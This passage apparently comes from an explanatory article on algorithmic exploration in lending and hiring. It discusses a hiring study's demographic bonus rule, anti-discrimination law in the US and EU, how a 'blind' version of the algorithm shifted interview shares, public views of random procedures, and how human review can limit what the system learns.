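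A lender can also explore without randomness. The bonus rule in the hiring study gives identical applicants the same score if they apply at the same time. But the main version used race, ethnicity and gender to calculate the score, so two applicants with the same qualifications could rank differently because of their race. Li and colleagues call this legally contentious. They note that American employment regulators check both whether individuals are treated differently and whether success rates differ substantially between groups, and that European Union law similarly prohibits direct and indirect discrimination.

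Removing the demographic information addresses the first concern but weakens the effect. In the hiring study, it reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 24% to 14% and raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants had received a smaller bonus because they were common in the applicant pool. Without demographic information, their less common education and work histories made them more unusual in the algorithm's data. The blind version still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and its selections had a much higher estimated yield. It might therefore be useful evidence in an American employment case that depends on whether a less discriminatory practice was available.

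Lee and colleagues distinguish exploration from affirmative action because exploration favours people about whom the lender is uncertain, whatever their group. In practice the two can be hard to separate. If a lender has few records on a minority, a measure of uncertainty that includes group membership will favour members of that minority because of their group. Whether a particular design is lawful depends on the country and the type of decision, and Lee and colleagues leave that question to further legal research.

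Applicants may object to a random procedure even when it is legal. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people's views of a random procedure depended partly on how familiar it was. People may think a lottery for school places is fair but be angry if a bank used one to decide on their loan.

An organisation can reduce some of these risks by having staff review each decision, but this can defeat the purpose of exploring. If reviewers reject the unfamiliar applicants the system selected, the system can't learn from those applicants' outcomes. In the hiring study, the algorithm could learn only from people whom the company's recruiters had also chosen.
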